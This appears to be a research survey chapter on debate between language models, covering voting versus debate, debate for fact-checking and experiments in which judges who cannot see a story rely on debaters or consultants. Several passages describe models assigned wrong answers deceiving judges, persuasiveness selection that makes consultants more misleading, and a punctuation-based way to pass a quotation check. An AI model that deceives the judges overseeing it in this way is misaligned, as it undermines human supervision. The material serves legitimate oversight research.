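Giving more weight to confident answers could protect a correct minority, but a model's confidence may be less informative when it criticises than when it proposes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates about how to score written work, in which a proposer model argued for a score and a critic model challenged it. They measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to their own words, and used another model to label serious failures of reasoning. When they compared an argument that had such a failure with one that did not, confidence identified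 the flawed argument 80.4% of the time for the proposer but only 63.4% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that treated both kinds of confidence alike could therefore give a mistaken critic too much influence. The confidence scores used by Zhu and colleagues may not have this weakness, because they trained their models to state confidence accurately.

Discussion can also make a panel of model judges less accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether another model had solved a problem correctly. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the proposed solution. In the debate trials, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. They stopped when all three agreed; otherwise, the majority decided. Some panels used different models, while others used one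 model at three levels of randomness.

Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration that Laddha and colleagues tested. Voting without discussion added only 0.06 points for panels of the best judges. The best single judge could see the reference answer and was already right 89.6% of the time, so discussion could correct few errors but could overturn many correct verdicts. The result may not carry over to judges without a reference answer, who would have more to learn from one another.

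### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test of discussion against voting gives both the same amount of computation. The table compares the number of answers per question in three sets of experiments. The accuracy figures are averages, comparable only within a row because the questions differ between rows. Zhu and colleagues' debates include both the varied start and the confidence training.

| Experiment | Model | Answers for the vote | Answers for the debate | Vote | Debate |
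|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 15 | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 15 | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 30 | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 30 | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 20 | 16 | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | 20 | 16 | 58.2% | 60.1% |

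Zhu and colleagues gave the vote only a sixth as many answers as debate, so their gains do not show that debate was the better use of computation. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is the fairest of the three, and ordinary debate beat the vote with both models. However, about 2.5 points of its 3.2-point lead with Qwen came from 60 questions on morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Counting answers also leaves out the computation that debate, unlike independent sampling, uses to read the other models' solutions before each revision.

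The tasks partly explain why Choi and colleagues' results favour voting and Zhao and colleagues' favour debate. Choi and colleagues found the largest advantages for voting in arithmetic and GSM8K, and voting was also ahead in three of Zhao and colleagues' four comparisons on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, debate led by 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.8 with OLMo. A difference in budget cannot explain the disagreement, because voting won in Choi and colleagues' study with a third as many answers as debate and lost in Zhao and colleagues' with slightly more answers than debate.

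A likely reason is that wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to be scattered over many numbers, so the correct answer can win with a modest share of the vote. On a multiple-choice question, copies of a model that share a misconception tend to pick the same wrong option, and further votes only repeat it. With twenty votes per question, Qwen still scored 30% on the morality questions.

The gain from discussion also depends on the model. Under the same procedure, Zhao and colleagues found almost no gain with Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent one with the newer Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues tested only older models, so their results may understate what current models gain from reading one another's arguments.

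Which method wins can still depend on the budget. Qian cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues that compared methods at equal budgets. Voting among independent samples won at some budget sizes, and debate or other ways of combining answers won at others. This may be because extra votes soon stop helping on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so further gains must come from something other than more samples.

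Developers can also save computation by holding a discussion only when it seems likely to help. Yoa and colleagues propose a system in which one model answers alone and stops if the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate high confidence. Otherwise, it consults one other model at a time and revises its answer. They report that this system beat both majority voting and ordinary debate while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. The method depends on the first model being uncertain when it is wrong, because a confident mistake never reaches a second model.

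## Checking factual claims against evidence

In most of the multi-agent debates described so far, the models relied on their training for facts. A fact-checking system can also search for documents, but it may miss the evidence it needs or misread the evidence it has. Debate could help with either problem.

### Cross-examination from memory

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) described an early method that used no outside evidence. One model cross-examines another about a claim the second model has made, on the theory that a false claim tends to contradict that model's other answers. The examiner writes questions about the claim, and the other model answers them one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. An unclear decision counts as a rejection.

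In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the same model answers Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the claim.

The researchers scored the method by F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that were false with the share of false claims that the examiner caught. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 85.4 when it played both roles and the majority result of three examinations decided the verdict. It scored 65.2 when told only to say "I don't know" if unsure.

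Much of this kind of gain may come from repeating the examination. On one set of questions, GPT-3 scored 78.0 with three examinations and 68.3 without follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues attributed the drop to the missing follow-ups, but a single examination with follow-ups scored only 68.5, so most of the drop probably came from losing the vote among the three examinations.

Cross-examination fails when a model's false beliefs are consistent with one another. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, the model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both answers are true of a cube, so the examiner had no contradiction to find. The researchers read a sample of 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong supporting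 answer.

False claims were easier to catch when a model had been told to make them. ChatGPT rejected 87 to 99% of these claims, depending on the set of questions, probably because the model's other answers still reflected what it had learned. Catching a mistake that a model wasn't told to make may require evidence from outside the model.

### Debate with search tools

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, gave two debaters different sources and let them search again in each round:

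1. Each debater writes a search query from the claim alone. One searches a database of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each reads the three best matches, then says whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it undecided.
2. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's last answer, keeps or rewrites its own query, searches again and gives a new answer.
3. A model scores every answer for faithfulness, the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support, and for relevance to the claim.
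4. The debate ends when both debaters agree and their scores pass set thresholds. If this hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides from the full exchange and the average scores.

One claim concerned the ownership of a newspaper, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. A first query about its "ownership history" returned only part of the answer. The debate then produced a better query, about the relationship between two companies, Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL. This returned new documents that described the chain of ownership, and the system then settled on a verdict of "supported".

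The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The debate without evidence is the assigned-opponent procedure from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*.

| Procedure | Average | AVeriTeC | FAVIQ | FEVEROUS | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no evidence | 47.0 | 33.0 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 62.0 |
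| Debate, no evidence | 52.9 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 71.0 |
| Debate, one search beforehand (MADKE) | 68.0 | 58.5 | 75.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |

The debate with one search scored 15 points higher than the debate without evidence, which is the biggest improvement. Tool-MAD's further gain of three points is less certain, because its 95% interval on AVeriTeC (56% to 69%) includes the score of the system that searched only once.

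Other tests also suggest that retrieval contributes to the gains. Tool-MAD's own debate procedure averaged 51.8% accuracy when neither debater had a tool, about 63% when both had the same tool and 71.0% when each had a different one. Letting debaters rewrite their queries added at most 2.5 points on any dataset, while using the faithfulness and relevance scores to control the debate added up to 4.5. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell slightly, but each extra round added new documents as well as new arguments, so this test doesn't separate their effects.

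Jeong and colleagues did not compare Tool-MAD with a majority vote, or with one model that read everything both debaters had found. Their results are good evidence for using two different sources, but they cannot show how much the debate added.

### Argument without retrieval

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead retrieves no evidence. One model writes arguments for and against a claim, which can have supporting and attacking arguments of their own, forming a tree. A judge rates each argument from 0 to 1, then picks the more persuasive one in every opposing pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for ranking competitors, converts these choices into a strength *θ* for each argument, where the probability that argument *a* beats argument *b* is *θ*ₐ/(*θ*ₐ + *θ*_b). ART averages this strength with the original rating.

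Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one argument on each side, both rated 0.6. The judge prefers the supporting argument, so that argument's *θ* is 1 and the opposing argument's is 0. Averaging each argument's rating with its *θ* gives strengths of 0.8 and 0.3. The difference, 0.5, moves the claim half of the remaining way to 1, to 0.75. ART accepts the claim because it is above 0.5. Without the comparison, the equal ratings would have cancelled out and left the claim at 0.5, which counts as false.

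ART's accuracy results are discouraging. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.2% when it answered directly. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when it wrote the arguments and Llama 3.3 70B judged them. But the 70B model scored 81.0% when it answered directly and 75.8% with ART, and adding a second layer of arguments cut its ART score to 58.2%. On the other two datasets, the 70B model also did better answering directly than with any version of ART.

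ART records which arguments decided the verdict, so a reader can contest them. But its judge chooses the more persuasive argument without checking either against a source. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that future work ground the arguments in sources such as Wikipedia.

### Separating argument from evidence

The claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas shows why the source of a gain is hard to identify. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HerO, an earlier fact-checking system, retrieved a figure of 36% for 2008 and a more recent figure of 52%. HerO relied on the older figure and wrongly refuted the claim.

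In a debate over the same documents, one debater might quote the 36% figure and call the claim false. Its opponent could quote the newer figure and reply that the 36% figure dates from 2008, while the claim is about the current population. The judge would then have good reason to rule that the evidence supports the claim.

A vote among several independent readings could correct the mistake as well as debate could, as long as a single reading is usually right. If the first search had found only the 2008 figure, neither method could have helped without another search. To isolate the effect of argument, an experiment must therefore give every method the same documents and compare debate with a vote that uses a similar amount of compute.

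The evidence given to debaters can greatly affect the results even when the debate procedure stays the same. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) changed what a shared memory passed to the debaters. Passing on contradictory facts, instead of choosing one of them, raised F1 by 0.340 on a scale from 0 to 1, at equal cost.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of argument. It compared three evaluators that each made one statement with three that discussed their findings. On one dataset, discussion raised one F1 score from 0.82 to 0.88 and the other from 0.64 to 0.73. But evaluators in both groups could search before making their statements, so the extra rounds of discussion may also have brought extra evidence.

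He et al. made the cleaner comparison by giving every method the same evidence for 500 AVeriTeC claims, which come from real fact-checking organisations. In their debates, two models argued opposite sides and a moderator gave the verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with GPT-4o, although the debaters ran on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

| Procedure | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence | Cost per claim |
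|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 | $0.006 |
| Vote of three | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 | $0.028 |
| Cooperation between two models | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 | not reported |
| Debate | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 | $0.021 |

Debate beat the vote by 4.6 points with the fact-checkers' evidence and by 3.0 with retrieved evidence, and it cost less. Without evidence, the vote did better. These gains are some of the best evidence that argument itself helps in fact-checking. Cooperation did almost as well as debate, so the benefit seems to come from exchanging views rather than from taking opposite sides. Better evidence mattered far more than the choice of procedure. Debate scored 18.4 points higher with the fact-checkers' evidence than with retrieved evidence.

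*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also found that collaborative debate beat competitive debate, in tests that included fact verification. When both debaters used the same model, however, every form of debate did worse than a single model.

A moderator can also fail after a good debate by refusing to take a side. With retrieved evidence, an untrained Llama moderator wrongly called the evidence conflicting at a rate of 26.2%, compared with 12.6% for a single Llama reader. Training reduced the moderator's rate to 1.5%. The trained moderator reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a trained single reader, but it had received an extra stage of training on its own mistakes. Without that stage, its accuracy was 67.2%.

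### More roles or a larger model

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using more computation to check a claim: using a larger model, asking one model several times, and dividing the work among several roles. They gave every method the same packet of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, and none could search for more. Most packets had eight passages, a mix of fact-checkers' notes on the claim and notes on other claims. The evidence supported 105 claims, refuted 105, was insufficient for 45 and conflicted for 45.

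In the researchers' multi-role procedure, called the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger quote passages as supporting or refuting the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then reads the quotations without being told who proposed them or what they are meant to show. A quotation normally counts only if the auditor interprets it the same way as the model that proposed it. Software derives the verdict from the remaining quotations, or abstains if there are none. The challenger never sees the advocate's argument, so the procedure tests opposing roles and an audit, but not rebuttal.

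The main comparison used two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. An abstention counts as a verdict of "not enough information", and the fourth column gives the accuracy of all other verdicts.

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Other verdicts | Share of these correct | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
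| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
| Tribunal, 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 | 299 |
| 9B judge, with the 9B Tribunal's verdict where it has one | 195 | not reported | not reported | about 21,000 | 157 |

The vote and the combination of judge and Tribunal each scored about three points higher than the 9B judge alone, using similar amounts of compute. Both gains are small, given that reordering the passages changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of claims. The Tribunal alone did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 claims.

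Some of those abstentions came from the Tribunal's rules. One claim was that tourism made up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the figures in the packet were 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The 9B and 27B judges both refuted the claim. The 27B Tribunal's auditor also found that the figures refuted it, but the Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. The Tribunal also almost never returned a verdict of conflicting evidence, so it could not get most of those 45 claims right.

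The larger judge, a 27B model, lost points for being strict. For example, one claim named two men and said they were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, but the 27B judge did not, because the evidence lacked the names. The researchers developed their prompts with the 9B model and switched off extended reasoning, so the result does not show that larger models are generally worse at this task.

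The Tribunal's verdicts depended much more on the auditor than on the proposing models. Changing the size of the proposing models altered whether the verdict was correct on 8 to 10% of claims, about the same as reordering the passages did for a judge. Changing the size of the auditor altered it on 19 to 20%. Using an auditor from a different model family, Gemma, did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the judge's. Every version of the Tribunal also overturned about 4 to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts.

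Models required to use genuine quotations could still choose irrelevant ones. When the researchers removed the fact-checkers' notes and left only passages written for other claims, the 9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, and the 9B judge on 43. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposing models quoted a passage that named a prank website, React 365, as the source of an unrelated statement. The auditor accepted the quotation, and the Tribunal ruled that the claim was refuted.

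In earlier experiments, the Tribunal could search archived web pages. Those hearings took about 12 or 13 model calls per claim, and 8 to 11 in every hundred failed to finish. With fixed packets of evidence, hearings took fewer than four calls and at most one in a hundred failed. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore revised their diagnosis of the earlier experiments, concluding that searching and long pages had caused most of the model calls and failures. The Tribunal still abstained on almost half of the claims with fixed packets, which suggests that its rules and auditor caused those abstentions.

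Fixing the evidence excludes one real benefit of debate, because an opponent's answer can prompt a better search query. But when a system such as Tool-MAD changes retrieval and debate together, researchers may credit debate with gains that came from better searches. They could measure the effects of retrieval and argument separately by saving every document the debaters retrieve, then giving the full set to a single model and to a vote. If debate still did better, the argument would have added something beyond the documents it helped to find.

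## Judges who cannot read the source

Four papers from 2022 to 2024 tested debate using variations on one design. Debaters read a long story, and a judge who has seen little or none of it chooses between two answers to a question about the story. The two earlier papers found that debate did not help, while the two later ones reported gains of about ten percentage points over consultancy.

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the reading-comprehension set that Guan and Hou later used in their training test. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens. The people who wrote and checked the questions had read the whole passage, and people working against a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions. Most of the passages in the debate experiments are old science-fiction stories. Each question has four options, but the debate experiments keep only the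 correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### Debates with the story at hand

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers. Each argued for one answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short extracts from the story as support. Writers earned $0.10 when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong one they had defended, which gave them an incentive to make wrong answers convincing. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story, shown alone, with the extracts marked, or with both extracts and arguments.

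The extracts helped judges, but adding the arguments did not. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had also found it the most tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts and 71.7% with both extracts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them.

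That experiment included no counter-arguments, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers add them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges were the best 16 of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. Judges with the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the opening arguments and 72.2% once they had read the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. Paying judges more to abstain when unsure made them more cautious but revealed no benefit from the arguments. About nine in ten of the counter-arguments that the researchers checked clearly responded to the opposing argument.

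### Hidden stories and skilled debaters

In 2023 Michael and colleagues tested debate with judges who could not read the story. Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of an average-length story per round. Between rounds, the judge had to state a probability for each answer and could question the debaters. The judge decided when to end the debate.

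The researchers scored each judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished 90% sure of the correct answer scored −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. Being 90% sure of the wrong answer after the same number of rounds scored −3.42. Judges did best on average by stating their true beliefs, and the charge for each round discouraged them from reading the whole story through quotations. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the debater's own side.

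Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

The ten-point gap is only modest evidence. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers did not develop the consultancy comparison until June, and the participants changed over those months. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and remained so after adjusting for differences between judges (*p* = 0.049).

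When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the gain from debate disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

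### Models as debaters

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate between models than with consultancy. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, writing at the same time, with up to 150 words per argument. A consultant had up to 300. In the main trial, 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Human judges with no help scored 60%, but on a separate set of 24 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. When it could read the whole story, it scored 92.5%.

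The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them. For each turn, a debater wrote 16 arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, read each argument alongside a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely a judge was to side with the debater. The argument with the highest estimate went into the debate. In one example, two arguments for the same answer received estimates of about 99.98% and 95%.

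To see what persuasiveness does to accuracy, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The GPT-4-Turbo debater with 16 attempts was rated 141 and an unassisted Claude 2.1 was rated 0, a gap that corresponds to the GPT-4-Turbo debater winning about 69% of the time. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, especially the more persuasive ones. When copies of the same debater argued over new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

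This was the first substantial evidence from language models for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but Khan and colleagues called it weak evidence. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is mild pressure compared with training a model to win. The debaters had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and some conceded when assigned a wrong answer. Such concessions make the debate easy to judge, so they raise the judge's accuracy without showing that debate can expose a determined liar.

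The models in these trials all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues had already cast doubt on the discouraging GPT-4 result from Michael and colleagues. Their first trial with human judges used the same long-context version of GPT-4, without selecting arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The finding about persuasive debaters has held up better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) replaced selection with training and again found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. The gain has been harder to reproduce on problems without a hidden source, which Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024.

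### Why the result changed

The table compares the experiments. The first row covers only the questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Debaters | Sample | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | Hired writers | 194 judges | 71.7% | 73.3%, same extracts without arguments |
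| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Hired writers | 16 judges | 72.2% | 74.8%, same extracts without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Skilled people | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4 | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | 953 judgments, 47 questions | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
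| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | 47 questions | 76% | 54%, consultancy |

The later gains do not contradict the earlier null result, because the comparison changed along with the procedure. The 2022 work tested whether adding arguments to a set of extracts helped judges. Work from 2023 onward tested whether two opposed debaters helped judges more than one consultant did, and the quotations differed between those conditions as well as the arguments. Neither later team gave human judges the debaters' quotations without the arguments.

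Hiding the story from judges was probably the main reason debate could improve their accuracy. Judges who could skim the story in 2022 answered correctly about 70% of the time without reading any arguments, so they could ignore the debaters. Judges who see only quotations have to use what the debaters provide. Michael and colleagues also suspected that this mattered, but no experiment varied only the judge's access to the story.

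Judges in 2022 could already verify a quotation by clicking on it to see it in the story. Judges who cannot see the story need quotations to be verified for them. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue but not quote, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

The evidence that longer debates help is mixed. In the 2023 debates, a debater never knew whether the judge would ask for another round, and so had to expect a reply to every claim. This may have kept debaters more honest than a fixed limit of one or two turns would have. But Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after the second. Human judges were as accurate when they read a fixed transcript as when they could question the debaters.

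There is better evidence that the quality of the debaters matters. Human judges did worse when Khan and colleagues used weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, as debaters. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common fault. Often the honest debater had missed a line in the story that would have settled the question.

### A genuine quotation that misleads

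An invented story shows how a verified quotation can mislead. The question is why Dr Hale destroys the ship's transmitter. One debater answers that she wants to stop the crew from calling for help, and quotes:

> "Nobody on Earth will ever hear from us again," said Hale, and she brought the hammer down.

The software marks the quotation as verified, and the judge moves to 80% for that answer. The opponent then quotes the next line:

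> "But neither will those things outside. They follow the signal."

Hale is protecting the crew. The first debater could reply that she had two motives, but would need another line from the story to support that. The judge moves to 90% for the opponent's answer. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge who stopped after the first quotation would have scored log₂(0.2), or −2.32. Another round improves the score to −0.20, including the 0.05 penalty for the extra round. With a consultant, the judge would have had to guess that the next line mattered and ask for it.

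A real case in Michael and colleagues went much the same way. In a story called *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans, and the debaters disagreed about why. The debater with the wrong answer said that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave this answer a probability of 70%. The opponent then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car, where it incriminates them. The judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer, that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats. In a different session, a judge considered the same question with a single consultant, who argued for the same wrong answer using the same quotation. Nobody supplied the later passage, and the judge got the question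 wrong.

The check can also miss changes in meaning. Khan and colleagues' software ignored punctuation and capital letters when it compared a quotation with the story, so a debater could have turned a character's question into a statement by replacing the question mark with a full stop, and the quotation would still have passed.

### Whether debate only brings passages to the judge

One criticism of these experiments is that, when a few paragraphs contain the answer, the debaters may help the judge mainly by finding those paragraphs rather than by arguing. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, supports this view. It examined 202 QuALITY questions about 20 stories and found that extracting paragraphs was enough to answer most of them.

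Michael and colleagues had tried to avoid such questions by using only those that careful readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context. They also found that more text does not by itself make a judge more accurate. Judges did worse with human consultants than with debaters, although the consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the debaters only 3.5%. The researchers suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent could have refuted it but did not, so a debater needs less evidence than a consultant.

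Yet the most direct test supports the critics' view. When Khan and colleagues had debaters present only quotations, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate than when it read both quotations and arguments. Any prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to persuade the judge. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said that they relied mostly on the quotations. Together with the 2022 result that extracts helped and arguments did not, this suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from the choice of passages.

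An opponent still affects that choice. A search tool returns whatever matches a query, while an opponent looks for the line that the other side left out, as with Pashkov's invoice. This would help a supervisor checking an answer against thousands of pages. However, Khan and colleagues expect debate to work only where debaters can point to evidence the judge can trust. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A model may also know things from its training that no document states, and these experiments provide little evidence about how it could prove them to a judge.

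### The consultant who must argue for a wrong answer

The other main criticism is that consultancy is too easy to beat, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues' own figures show how much this matters. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, which means that judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If half of all consultancies were dishonest, the overall figure of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. For a consultant who argues for the correct answer with probability *q*, the judge's expected accuracy would then be

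60% + 28% × *q*.

This gives 74% when *q* is 0.5 and 84%, the same as debate, when *q* is about 0.86. A model that usually knows the answer and argues for what it believes could therefore help a judge as much as a debate, with half as many models. The calculation assumes judges would behave as they did in the experiment. If they knew the consultant was usually right, they would probably trust it more, which would help them on most questions and hurt them on the rest.

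Michael and colleagues chose the even split partly to give the judge the same starting odds in debate and consultancy. It also fits the worst case they had in mind, in which a supervisor cannot tell true answers from false ones and so does not know *q*. Khan and colleagues' results strengthen the case for an even split, because selecting for persuasiveness made consultants more misleading and debaters more useful. If training has the same effect, a consultant that looks adequate today could give worse advice as developers reward it for convincing people.

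Debate also did well against other baselines. In Khan and colleagues' trials, both human and model judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than with no help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a harder comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Debate still did better. However, neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer. Fabien Roger proposed doing so in *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post that Elasky and colleagues cite. This is a fairer test of whether a model that usually gives honest advice needs an opponent.

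## Judges who can see the whole problem

A supervisor can have every relevant document and still miss a bug in a program or a bad step in a proof. In such cases the debaters have no hidden passage to quote, so the gains in the QuALITY experiments may not carry over.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text only and covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and a range of academic subjects. The sixth had college-level questions with images.

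Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. The table compares debate with the harder baseline of direct answering without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
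|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.11). The one favourable result in the last column is weak evidence, because a threshold adjusted for four judges would be about 0.0125 instead of 0.05. Even on the questions about hidden articles, every judge did better when given the article than when given a debate about it.

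Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debaters that were copies of itself. The most informative judges were therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which benefited slightly or not at all. The researchers suspected one reason was that developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments. Human judges may also respond differently, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't help weaker models do so.

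Neither cutting the debate from three rounds to one nor letting debaters choose the best of four drafts had a significant effect. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a weak judge that works through the problem may ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

### When a model defends its own answer

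Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where a model argued for the answer it would have given by itself. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. A single consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

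These two effects can cancel out in the accuracy figure. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. With a consultant, the judge accepts 80 of the 84 right answers and 14 of the 16 wrong ones, so it makes 82 correct decisions. With a debate, it accepts 75 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so it again makes 82 correct decisions. If the judge's decisions were used as rewards in training, the model would be rewarded for five fewer wrong answers and five fewer right ones with debate than with a consultant.

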